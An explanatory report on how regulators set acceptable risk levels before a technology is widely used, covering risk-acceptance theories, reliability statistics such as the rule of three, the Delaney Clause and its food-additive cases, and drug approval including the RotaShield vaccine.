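# Setting Acceptable Risk Levels for a Technology Before It Has Been Used

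## What it means to decide on acceptable risk in advance

Acceptable risk is the level of risk that a decision-maker is willing to permit in return for a technology's benefits. For most technologies, nobody chose that level beforehand. Railways, cars and X-ray machines came into use, accidents happened, and rules followed. Occasionally regulators fix a limit while the technology is still in the laboratory or in small trials. They have done this, or something close to it, for food additives, new medicines, civil aircraft, nuclear reactors, recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) and automated cars. Governments and developers are now doing it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The result is often a risk threshold, which is a limit, stated in numbers or words, on the likelihood of a harm of a given severity.

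In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a technology. While a technology is young, society can still control it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are plain, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the slowness to groups that have grown up around the technology, which have an interest in keeping it and obstruct attempts to control it.

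Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies that they could correct cheaply, to keep several options open, and to build many small units instead of a few very large ones. He put more weight on these measures than on better forecasting. As Genus and Stirling read him, he also thought that knowledge about a whole class of similar decisions could help people avoid big mistakes before anyone had operated the technology. A threshold fixed in advance depends heavily on such knowledge. Whoever sets it has to draw on other technologies, models or small tests, and hope that the number will still make sense once millions of people use the technology.

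### Three judgements inside one number

A limit on acceptable risk, such as one death a year per million users, involves three questions. The first is how much harm people should tolerate, and for what benefit, which is a matter of values. The second is how large the risk is, which is a matter of fact, even where nobody can find it out. The third is how much proof the regulator should demand before treating a product as within the limit. Statistics help answer this, but the answer also depends on whether it is worse to admit a dangerous product or to keep out a safe one.

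In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) distinguish between building a system that reaches a required level of dependability and validating it, which means gaining confidence that it has reached that level. They were writing about computers that control aircraft, trains and industrial plants, and they worried that engineers had begun to write requirements that a system might well meet without anyone being able to confirm it. This possibility is easy to miss when a threshold states only how much harm is tolerated and not how strong the evidence must be that the system meets it.

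### Ways of choosing the level

A regulator can start from the risks that people already run. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, argued that society had arrived at acceptable balances of benefit and harm by trial, error and later correction. If so, accident statistics ought to reveal what people accept. Starr plotted the risk of death from several activities against the money value of their benefits. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reprint what he concluded:

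- The public accepts risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, that are roughly 1,000 times as great as those it accepts from involuntary ones.
- Acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so that twice the benefit would justify eight times the risk.
- The death rate from disease seems to act as a psychological yardstick for other risks.

If these relationships had held, setting a limit in advance would have been fairly easy. A regulator could have estimated the benefit of a new technology, decided whether exposure to it was voluntary, and read the permitted risk off a chart.

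Otway and Cohen reworked Starr's data and could not reproduce his curves. Part of the evidence for the cubic law came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. But only part of a miner's wage is payment for danger, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted two dollars an hour as basic pay, the relationship became roughly linear. In their best fits, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The involuntary fit rested on three data points, because they excluded natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two fitted curves cross, so the gap between them is not a constant factor of a thousand. Changing a single assumption could also move a point a long way. For example, Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another defensible method gave about $100. Otway and Cohen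 also note that Starr had attached caveats to his figures, which later users dropped.

Using accident records to set acceptable risk has a more basic problem that better data would not fix. The records show what people put up with, often without knowing the risk or having much choice, which is weak evidence of what they would agree to. A new technology also has no accident record, so the regulator must choose something to compare it with, and that choice can determine what level of risk counts as acceptable.

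Researchers can instead ask people directly. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) did so in *How safe is safe enough?*, with 76 participants from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. For each of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, participants judged whether the present risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives an "acceptable" level.

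The answers were evidence against Starr's assumption that trial and error had already produced balances of risk and benefit that people accept. Half of all the judgements were that the activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was about right, and 10% that it could be riskier. The results partly supported Starr on benefits, since participants tolerated somewhat higher risks from activities they thought more beneficial, though the correlations were modest (0.42 and 0.31 in the two groups). Voluntariness was only one of several influences. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, list familiarity, control, the potential for catastrophe, fairness and the state of knowledge as others. Dread mattered most, and the more of it a hazard evoked, the more strictly people wanted government to regulate that hazard.

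Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Participants ranked the 30 items by risk in much the same order as before (the rank correlation was 0.83), but views on what was acceptable had changed a great deal. Only 26% of the judgements now called for more safety, and the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item but asked for almost no reduction in that risk.

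The two samples differed, and many of the activities had become safer in the meantime, so the different answers do not necessarily mean that people's standards had changed. Still, a regulator would have derived different limits from the 1978 answers than from the 2013 answers. Both groups were also judging things they knew, and the instructions in both studies described the task as "difficult, if not impossible". With an unused technology, people could judge only a description.

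Cost-benefit analysis does not require anyone to set a limit on risk. The analyst lists the possible outcomes, puts a price on each, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* says this is very likely the most used economic method in the United States for evaluating technological projects, from liquefied gas terminals to yellow dye in margarine, and notes that many philosophers object to it. Analysts usually derive the price of a death from labour markets. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* gives the arithmetic: if workers who face an extra annual risk of death of 1 in 100,000 earn $61 more a year, then 100,000 such workers together receive $6.1 million for one expected death. A safety measure passes if it costs less than $6.1 million for each death it prevents.

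But wages depend on many things besides danger. Otway and Cohen noted that small American coal mines generally paid less than large ones, despite having more accidents. The total also doesn't show who gains and who bears the risk, which matters when they are different people. Even if analysts can put an exact dollar value on a death, they still have to guess how many deaths a technology will cause when nobody has used it.

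British law can require people to reduce a risk without setting a numerical target. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that a precaution is "reasonably practicable" if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An employer therefore has to keep adding precautions, even when the risk is already small, until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. But a technology can be as safe as is reasonably practicable and still be very dangerous, so meeting the test does not establish that anyone should use it. For that reason, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also applies an upper limit, above which it regards a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits. Applying the test also requires knowing which precautions exist and roughly how much risk each removes, and with a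 new technology people may know neither.

### How much testing can show

Once a regulator has set an acceptable risk level, by whatever method, someone has to show that the technology meets it. The simplest evidence is a series of trials in which nothing goes wrong, and a short calculation gives the strongest claim those trials can support.

Suppose a product fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean trials, a tester can find the largest p for which such a run is still plausible. By convention, a run is implausible if its chance is below 5%, so the tester sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n independent trials produce no failure, then, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result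 statisticians call the rule of three.

If 1,500 patients take a medicine in trials and none suffers a particular serious harm, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the risk of that harm of 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. If a million people then take the medicine, as many as 2,000 could suffer the harm, which would still be consistent with the trial result.

The standard of proof can also determine whether the medicine is approved. If the regulator's limit is 1 in 1,000, the medicine fails at 95% confidence, because the data from the 1,500 patients are consistent with a risk of up to 1 in 500. A regulator with the same limit who required only 50% confidence would calculate an upper bound of about 1 in 2,200 from the same data and approve the medicine.

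Very low failure rates take impractically long to verify by testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, the figure civil aviation uses for its most serious failures, a test must run for about three billion hours without a failure. A single copy of the system would have to run for some 340,000 years, and a thousand copies running day and night would take 340 years. John Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) gives a lower figure of 114,000 years, which is a billion hours. But a system that fails at exactly the limit rate has a 37% chance of running that long without a failure, so a failure-free test of that length gives only 63% confidence. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement for 95% confidence rises from three billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

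All this assumes that the trials resemble real use, which Downer considers the harder problem. A test can differ from real use in endless ways, and engineers have no rigorous procedure for deciding which differences matter. He gives the example of American infantry rifles in Vietnam, where humidity and changed habits of discipline undermined much of the existing reliability data. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that engineers cannot calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

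Testers could also repair each fault they find and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, tried this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, using results from an earlier experiment on six programs. One program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% over the first six stages of debugging. They extended the trend to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

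Frequent faults show up early in testing and rare ones remain, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system on which testers spent almost twelve times as long to reach the 130th failure as to reach the 40th, but by then the expected time to the next failure had not quite quadrupled.

### What earlier knowledge can add

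Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its maker built it or how its predecessors performed. Bayesian statistics can take account of this knowledge. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises it as results come in. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that "confidence" has a different meaning in this approach. In the classical calculation, it measures how severely the test would have challenged an unreliable system, while in the Bayesian one it is a degree of belief about the failure rate itself.

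If the prior is an exponential distribution over failure rates, which is a convenient choice, it is equivalent to some number of imaginary failure-free hours, b. After t real hours without failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(b + t), compared with 3/t from testing alone, so prior evidence shortens the test. But if the target is one failure in a billion hours and the tester can run only a million hours, b has to be about 2,999 million. The test then contributes one part in three thousand of the evidence, and the rest has to come from what the assessor believed before testing.

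Simple systems offer more hope, because they may contain no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70% confident is fault-free, with a limit of one failure in 10,000 demands. The rule of three alone would require 30,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor's remaining 30% of belief is placed on the least favourable case, a failure rate just above the limit, Bayes' rule gives a confidence of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9999ⁿ) after n such tests, which reaches 95% at about 21,000. If the assessor starts at 90%, about 7,500 tests are enough. Only the assessor's starting confidence differs between the two calculations, so a regulator who accepts the shorter test has to ask where the 90% came from. If the assessor allows that the tests may not be independent, confidence rises more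 slowly and levels off short of certainty.

Evidence from an earlier setting can also raise confidence only so far. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) analyzes an automated vehicle that has driven 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its old setting raises confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899. Confidence levels off there, at a value that depends on the assessor's starting assumptions as well as the amount of earlier driving.

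Engineers can also reason from a system's structure. If either of two components can do the job, and each fails once in 10,000 uses, both will fail together once in 100 million uses, provided their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates, because confirming it would take as much testing as the method was meant to save. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining all these sources of evidence raised the level an assessor could validate, but not nearly enough for the most demanding requirements. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the achievable level "relatively modest". A looser limit can therefore have the advantage over a strict one that someone can check whether the system meets it.

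### Questions beyond science, and the case for trial and error

Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had already named this problem in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972). He called questions trans-scientific if they can be stated in scientific language but science cannot answer them. One of his examples was whether a very low dose of radiation, 150 millirem, raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent. Settling that by direct experiment at 95% confidence would take about eight billion mice. Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which was impractical to measure directly because it would require running a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. Weinberg thought such questions were still meaningful and that experts could say useful things about them, but that scientists should admit where their science stopped and that the public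 had a rightful part in the decision beyond that point.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, by contrast, opposed any "right" to protection against risk in a 1980 remark that Saner's *Imposed Risk Controversies* uses as an epigraph, and he developed the position in *Searching for Safety* (1988). If nobody may try a technology until someone has shown it to be safe, nobody can gather the experience that would show it. Wildavsky called this rule "trial without error". It also harms people whom the blocked technology would have helped, and that harm is hard to see. A society that spends money guarding against imagined dangers has less left for unexpected ones. He preferred what he called resilience, the capacity to absorb harm, learn from it and recover, and he reserved anticipation for dangers that people understand well and can predict with some confidence.

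The usual reply is that some errors cannot be undone. Trial and error works when people can notice a mistake quickly, the damage is limited, and they can stop. If a chemical causes cancer only after twenty years, people will not notice the mistake quickly, and if an organism spreads after its release, they may be unable to stop it. Wildavsky's defenders can answer that delay sometimes does irreversible harm too, as when a patient dies before a drug becomes available. They can also say that judging in advance which errors are reversible requires the kind of prediction he distrusted. That is a fair point, but it does not justify trying everything. When a single failure could be catastrophic, even a rough guess about irreversibility is useful, because testing the guess could cause the catastrophe.

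Regulators often take a middle course and allow limited use before wider use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version from Bishop and colleagues, called confidence bootstrapping. The operator starts with a small deployment, and each period of safe operation supports a cautious prediction about a limited further period. This keeps exposure low while little is known about the risk, but it relies on early failures being survivable and easy to notice.

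### Four questions for each case

These arguments are not enough to establish whether limits set in advance work. That also requires looking at what happened when people tried them. The attempts differ greatly, but they can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

Judging a risk level set in advance means asking whether the regulator kept it, whether anyone could show compliance before use, and whether later experience agreed with the prediction. A limit can remain formally in force while officials reinterpret it, grant exceptions or quietly stop applying it. Showing compliance before use requires testing or an argument that does not assume its conclusion. Checking the prediction requires deployment experience, meaning records of how a technology performs in ordinary use rather than in tests, trials or models. If a failure is rare enough, even decades of these records may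 not be enough.

Finally, the level may not cover the harms that occur. A technology can stay within its limit for one kind of failure and still injure people in a way that nobody thought to limit. The threshold may then be of little use, even if the prediction was quite accurate.

The answers also depend on how much experience with the technology already existed when the regulator set the level, and this varies widely among decisions made "in advance". A new medicine has usually been tested in hundreds or thousands of patients before a regulator rules on it, and the United States had been running commercial nuclear reactors for decades when it adopted numerical safety goals for them.

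## Zero cancer risk in food additives: the Delaney Clause

In 1958 the US Congress began to require proof that a new food additive was safe before anyone could sell it. The law included a sentence now known as the Delaney Clause, after James Delaney, a New York congressman who had led an inquiry into chemicals in food. The clause forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve any additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the dose or the risk. Congress added a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

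The Delaney Clause set the acceptable cancer risk at zero for every food additive, including those not yet invented. For other harms, the law requires only what FDA calls "a reasonable certainty of no harm", and the agency can consider how much people eat and how wide the safety margin is. Congress exempted ingredients that experts generally recognised as safe, often because people had eaten them for a long time. The clause also applied to some substances already in use. Two of its best-known targets, saccharin and Red Dye No. 3, had been in food for decades before animal studies linked them to cancer.

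### Why zero looked workable

In 1958 nobody had an accepted way to calculate a safe dose of a carcinogen. Many scientists thought a single damaged cell could grow into a tumour, in which case no dose was certain to be harmless. Arthur Flemming, the US health secretary, defended the clause to Congress in 1960 by arguing that scientists did not yet know how much of a carcinogen was safe.

Zero risk also seemed achievable. Chemists usually measured residues in parts per million, so a substance present at a few parts per billion was effectively absent. Laboratories had tested few chemicals for cancer risk, so banning the ones that failed would affect few products.

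By the 1970s instruments could detect chemicals at parts per billion, and later at parts per trillion. They found traces of carcinogens in food that had passed as clean, although the food itself was no different. Laboratories were also testing many more chemicals and finding more that caused tumours. The legal limit stayed at zero, but each improvement in the instruments made it harder to meet.

### From "no residue" to one in a million

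Congress made the first exception in 1962, for drugs and feed additives given to livestock. The main substance at issue was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers used to fatten cattle. The exception allowed a carcinogen if it did not harm the animals and an approved test could find no residue in their meat, milk or eggs. Whether a product met the residue condition therefore depended on how sensitive the test was, and in the early 1970s newer methods found DES in beef liver at levels that older methods would have missed.

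The FDA now had to specify how sensitive a test must be. As *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* describes, the agency reasoned that some cancer risks are too small to matter. It would estimate the dose that carried such a risk and require a test that could detect the corresponding amount in food. Meat that passed this test might still contain some of the drug, but would legally count as having none.

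This required a number, and in 1973 FDA proposed a lifetime risk of 1 in 100 million. The figure came from a 1961 paper by Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the National Cancer Institute, who defined "virtual safety" as that level and acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary. Kelly (1991) reports in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* that Mantel, asked where the figure came from, said "we just pulled it out of a hat". According to Kelly, the government had asked the institute for help after the cranberry scare of 1959, when officials found just before Thanksgiving that part of the crop contained a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats.

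FDA's final rule of 1977 allowed a risk 100 times as high, 1 in a million. Joseph Rodricks, a former FDA toxicologist, later credited Peter Barton Hutt, the agency's chief lawyer in the early 1970s, with making the change "after extensive discussions". In the rule, quoted in *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings*, FDA called this level "of insignificant public health concern" and noted that the average American had a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying in a car accident each year. Over 70 years that comes to about 1 in 58, or some 17,000 times the permitted cancer risk. FDA banned DES in livestock in 1979, but the figure of 1 in a million remained in use.

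The number spread well beyond animal drugs. It usually means one extra case of cancer for every million people exposed over a 70-year lifetime. Cancer caused roughly one in four American deaths when *Acceptable Cancer Risk* appeared in 1992, so among a million people the standard would add one case to about 250,000 cancer deaths. Econlib's *Risk and Safety* traces the standard to the FDA's search for a number that was "essentially equivalent to zero". Kelly found no scientific basis for the standard.

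Kelly is right that no experiment could have produced the figure, but that is true of any level of acceptable risk. A stronger criticism is that agencies applied the standard inconsistently. A National Academies appendix lists cancer risks from industrial emissions that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepted in the 1980s, some as high as 3 in 1,000 for zinc oxide plants.

### How the risk is calculated

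A risk of 1 in a million is too small to observe in animals. By the rule of three, it would take three million tumour-free animals to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below that level, and animals also develop tumours for other reasons. A typical study uses about 50 animals of each sex at each dose. If none of 50 develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 6%. Toxicologists therefore give the animals very large doses, to make any effect big enough to see, and then use a mathematical model to estimate the risk at the small doses people consume.

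Suppose rats receive 100 milligrams of a substance per kilogram of body weight a day, and the results are consistent with an extra tumour risk of up to 10%. The simplest model is a straight line, in which halving the dose halves the risk. Reducing the risk from 10% to 1 in a million means dividing it by 100,000, so the dose must also be divided by 100,000, which gives 1 microgram per kilogram a day.

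Mantel and Bryan used a curve instead. They assumed that individuals' tolerances for a carcinogen follow a bell curve when plotted against the logarithm of the dose. They also assumed that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk one standard deviation further down the tail. A risk of 10% lies 1.28 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a risk of 1 in a million lies 4.75 below it. The difference is 3.47, so the dose must fall by a factor of 10^3.47, or about 3,000.

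The two models give these permitted daily doses, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight:

| Permitted lifetime risk | Straight line | Mantel and Bryan's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 34 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 4.7 |

With the same rat data and the same permitted risk of 1 in a million, Mantel and Bryan's curve allows 34 times as much of the substance as the straight line. When FDA relaxed the permitted risk a hundredfold, the permitted dose on Mantel and Bryan's curve rose only about sevenfold. In 1979 FDA proposed switching to the straight line, which in this example would have more than cancelled that increase.

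To convert the dose into a sensitivity requirement for a test, the regulator needs to know how much people eat. At 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, a 70-kilogram person could consume 70 micrograms a day. If that person eats 500 grams of meat a day, the test has to detect 140 parts per billion.

Other assumptions also affect the estimate. FDA traditionally converted doses from rats to people by body weight, while EPA used body surface area, which makes the permitted dose about six times lower. Regulators also tend to use the upper end of the statistical uncertainty, which the Cato Institute's *EPA Risk Analysis* criticises. The most important assumption is that small doses carry some risk. If a substance causes tumours only by disrupting the body at high doses, the true risk at low doses may be zero, and neither model would show this.

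### Saccharin

Saccharin was a popular product that the clause threatened to take off the market. Americans had used the sweetener since about 1900, and after the government banned its main rival, cyclamate, in 1969, it was the only artificial sweetener widely available. In 1977 a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats whose diet was 5% saccharin. The tumours were mostly in males, and were more common in rats exposed from conception than in their parents. FDA proposed a ban, but also said that a person would have to drink about 800 cans of diet soda a day to match the rats' dose, which made the ban harder to defend to the public.

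Diabetics, dieters and the soft drinks industry objected, and within months Congress imposed an 18-month moratorium on the ban. It required a warning label in the meantime and then kept extending the moratorium. Congress did not insist on zero risk once the drawbacks became obvious, but it left the clause itself unchanged.

Estimating the risk would not have settled whether to allow saccharin. In 1978 the National Academy of Sciences used several models to convert the results from rats into cases of human bladder cancer. The estimates for the whole US population over 70 years ranged from 0.22 to 1,144,000 cases, which a regulator could have used to justify almost any decision.

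Later research traced the tumours to crystals that saccharin, at high doses, helps to form in the urine of male rats. The crystals injure the bladder lining, which then grows back abnormally fast. Saccharin did cause cancer in rats, but this was a poor predictor of its effect on people, whose urine has a different composition. Studies of people who used saccharin did not find a consistent increase in bladder cancer. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991, and Congress dropped the warning label in 2000.

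### The courts and the pesticide reform

FDA also tried to exempt very small risks from the clause. In 1986 it approved two colourings for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both had caused cancer in animals. It estimated the lifetime risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19, and argued that the clause did not apply to such trivial risks. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court held that Congress had meant the clause to be "extraordinarily rigid". FDA removed Red No. 19 from its approved list the next year (Federal Register, 1988).

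EPA could weigh risks against benefits when it set limits for pesticide residues on raw crops. But if processing concentrated a residue above the raw-crop limit, the law treated it as a food additive, and the Delaney Clause applied. A pesticide could therefore be legal on grapes and illegal in raisins. EPA had approved four such pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) before there was evidence that they caused cancer, according to ELR's *Les v. Reilly* (1992). In 1988 it concluded that they did, but kept the approvals because it considered the risk negligible. In *Les v. Reilly*, another appeals court ruled that EPA had no power to make that exception.

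The ruling threatened pesticides whose estimated risks were tiny, while leaving other residues on fresh food, some of them riskier, under a looser standard. Removing a low-risk pesticide could even increase the danger if farmers replaced it with something worse. A 1993 National Academy of Sciences report had also found that the existing rules did not properly account for children, who eat and react differently from adults. *Two Decades of Enhancing Children's Environmental Health Protection* describes the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 as a compromise between the public's concern for children and the industry's dislike of the clause. The Act removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm in both raw and processed food, with an extra safety margin for children. For carcinogens with no known safe dose, EPA has generally taken this to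 mean a lifetime risk of around 1 in a million.

### Red Dye No. 3

Additives and colourings stayed under the clause. Red Dye No. 3, which gives sweets and icing a cherry-red colour, had been on the government's approved list since 1907. In 1990 the FDA ended its use in cosmetics and externally applied drugs because it caused thyroid tumours in male rats, but still allowed it in food and in drugs that people swallow. In 2022 consumer groups petitioned the agency to apply the clause to those uses too, and in January 2025 the FDA agreed.

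FDA did not think the dye was dangerous. In its order (Federal Register, 2025), the agency explained that high doses raise levels of a hormone that stimulates the rat thyroid, and that rodents are much more sensitive to this than people are. Female rats, mice, gerbils and dogs did not develop the tumours. The highest human intake that FDA estimated was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram a day, about 1/143 of a dose that had no such hormonal effect in rats. FDA concluded that the dye met the ordinary standard of reasonable certainty of no harm. But the clause applies whether or not the cancer is relevant to humans, so the agency had to revoke the approvals.

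As of December 2026, the revocation has not taken effect. An objection from Micro-Tracers, a company that uses the dye to check whether animal feed is well mixed, automatically suspended it. According to The Daily Intake's *FDA Denies Request for Public Hearing on Repeal of Authorizations*, FDA has since rejected the objection and confirmed the original dates. Manufacturers can use the dye in food until 15 January 2027 and in ingested drugs until 18 January 2028, though FDA has asked food companies to stop sooner. The agency applied the clause again in November 2026, announcing that it would revoke approval for methylene chloride, a solvent that causes cancer in laboratory animals, in inks for marking fruit and vegetables (FDA, 2026).

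### For and against a zero rule

The best argument for the clause is that it does not need a risk estimate. Competent scientists can use the same rat data to predict either no cancers or a million, so a rule that depends only on whether the animals got cancer is much easier to apply. It also gives companies less to lobby about, since the agency cannot bargain over what counts as a small risk. And a mistaken ban may do little harm if the additive is only used to colour icing. The same agency can accept serious side effects from a medicine because patients may benefit, but even a small risk of cancer is harder to justify for a colouring.

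These advantages were smaller in practice. Companies and consumers who could not bargain with FDA over saccharin went to Congress and won. A clear rule also did not guarantee prompt action, since FDA decided on Red No. 3 in food 35 years after it decided on the dye in cosmetics. Coneski and Rainer (2025) argue that Congress should reword the clause so that FDA can consider all available science. That would have spared Red No. 3 but would also bring back the arguments over mechanisms and models that the clause was meant to avoid.

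It is also impossible to know how many cancers the clause has prevented. If an additive would have caused one extra case per million people, researchers could not have distinguished those cases from the hundreds of thousands that occur anyway.

The clause covers only cancer, so it did not apply to a much larger harm from food, the increased risk of heart disease from partially hydrogenated oils. Manufacturers had used these oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, since the early twentieth century and treated them as generally recognised as safe. In 2013 FDA estimated that removing them from food could prevent up to 7,000 deaths a year.

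## New medicines: approval on limited evidence

The FDA has no fixed limit on the harm a new medicine may do. It asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use, so the same drug can be acceptable for one group of patients and not for another. In the late 1950s, doctors in many countries gave thalidomide to pregnant women for sleeplessness and nausea, and it left about 10,000 babies with severe limb defects and other damage. The FDA has since approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy (1998) and a bone marrow cancer (2006), with strict controls to prevent pregnancy.

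The FDA had not approved thalidomide at the time of the disaster, because one of its reviewers kept asking for more safety data. But the scandal helped push a new drug law through Congress in 1962. Companies already had to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug, and the new law also required them to prove by "substantial evidence" that it worked. The FDA interpreted this to mean two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. Proof of benefit matters for risk too, since patients have no reason to accept side effects from a drug that does nothing.

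Under the FDA's current benefit-risk framework, set out in 2023 guidance, reviewers consider how serious the condition is, what other treatments exist, what benefits the trials found, and what the risks are and whether doctors can manage them. For each factor, they write down the evidence, the remaining uncertainties and their conclusion. The framework has no formula for combining these conclusions, so the agency can accept heart damage from a cancer drug that it would not accept from a hay fever tablet. Without a formula, however, nobody outside the agency can say beforehand how much harm would be too much, or easily check whether two decisions used the same standard.

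### How many people try a medicine first

A new medicine reaches people in stages. Phase 1 trials usually involve 20 to 100 people, phase 2 trials up to several hundred, and phase 3 trials between several hundred and a few thousand. Guidance from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common rules, calls for enough results from animals or earlier human studies before each trial to indicate that the drug is acceptably safe for that trial. It also calls for changes to ongoing and later trials as new findings come in. Each stage therefore exposes more people only after a smaller group has taken the drug without unacceptable harm.

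ICH's *Population Exposure* (guideline E1, 1995) recommends that about 1,500 people take a medicine before approval if it is intended for more than six months' use in conditions that are not life-threatening. These should include 300 to 600 people treated for six months and 100 treated for a year. The table applies the rule of three to these numbers and gives the chance that each group would contain no case of a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000.

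| Patients | Length of treatment | Highest risk consistent with no cases (95% confidence) | Chance of seeing no case of a 1-in-1,000 harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | any | 1 in 500 | 22% |
| 600 | six months | 1 in 200 | 55% |
| 300 | six months | 1 in 100 | 74% |
| 100 | one year | 3 in 100 | 90% |

ICH said it did not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, and it described the number of patients to follow for a year as largely a matter of judgement. It accepted so few mainly because most side effects seem to begin within the first few months of treatment. It also said that companies may need to test more people than usual if the benefit is small, if healthy people will take the product to prevent a disease, or if animal studies or related drugs suggest a delayed harm. They may test fewer if the disease is rare.

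E1 therefore specifies an amount of evidence without setting a limit on acceptable harm. A company can show before approval that it has met the guideline by counting patients, but meeting it does not show that the medicine's risk is below any particular level.

### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s it sent about 50,000 American children to hospital each year but killed only about 20, because hospitals could treat the dehydration. Worldwide it killed an estimated 600,000 children under five every year. RotaShield, made by Wyeth, was the first rotavirus vaccine on the American market. *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story* (Glass, Tate and colleagues, 2021) reports that it prevented 61% to 91% of severe rotavirus diarrhoea in trials.

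In those trials, some infants developed intussusception, in which one section of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Without prompt treatment it can be fatal. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a 1999 report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists five cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 who did not get the vaccine. The rate was more than twice as high in the vaccinated group, but with only six cases, the difference could be due to chance. Vaccinated infants made up 68% of the total, so even if the vaccine had no effect on the risk, five or more of the six cases would occur among them about 39% of the time.

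The FDA approved RotaShield on 31 August 1998. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended watching for it. By 7 July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases in vaccinated infants to the national reporting system. Eight of these infants needed surgery, and all 15 recovered.

It was unclear whether the vaccine was to blame. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and CDC calculated that 14 to 16 would have developed intussusception within a week of a dose by coincidence. The number of cases reported in that period was within the expected range, but doctors do not report every case, so the true number could have been much higher. Records from a California health insurer showed 314 cases per 100,000 infant-years in the week after vaccination, compared with 45 among infants who had not received the vaccine.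 The difference was based on so few cases that it was not statistically significant. A study in Minnesota found a similar rate after vaccination. CDC considered none of the three sources conclusive, but all three suggested that the vaccine increased the risk, and it recommended suspending vaccination until November, before the next rotavirus season.

Wyeth withdrew RotaShield on 15 October 1999. Later studies put the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and *Rotavirus Vaccines* gives a range of 1 in 4,670 to 1 in 9,474. At those rates, the vaccine would have caused one or two of the five cases in the original trials. The trials involved almost seven times as many people as E1 recommends, but were still far too small to distinguish such a risk from chance. The monitoring found the problem within a year, although some 600,000 children had already received the vaccine.

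### The successors and the dispute over withdrawal

After RotaShield, makers of other rotavirus vaccines had to test for this rare harm before approval. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes how Merck tested its vaccine RotaTeq for it in a trial of about 70,000 infants in 11 countries. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo.

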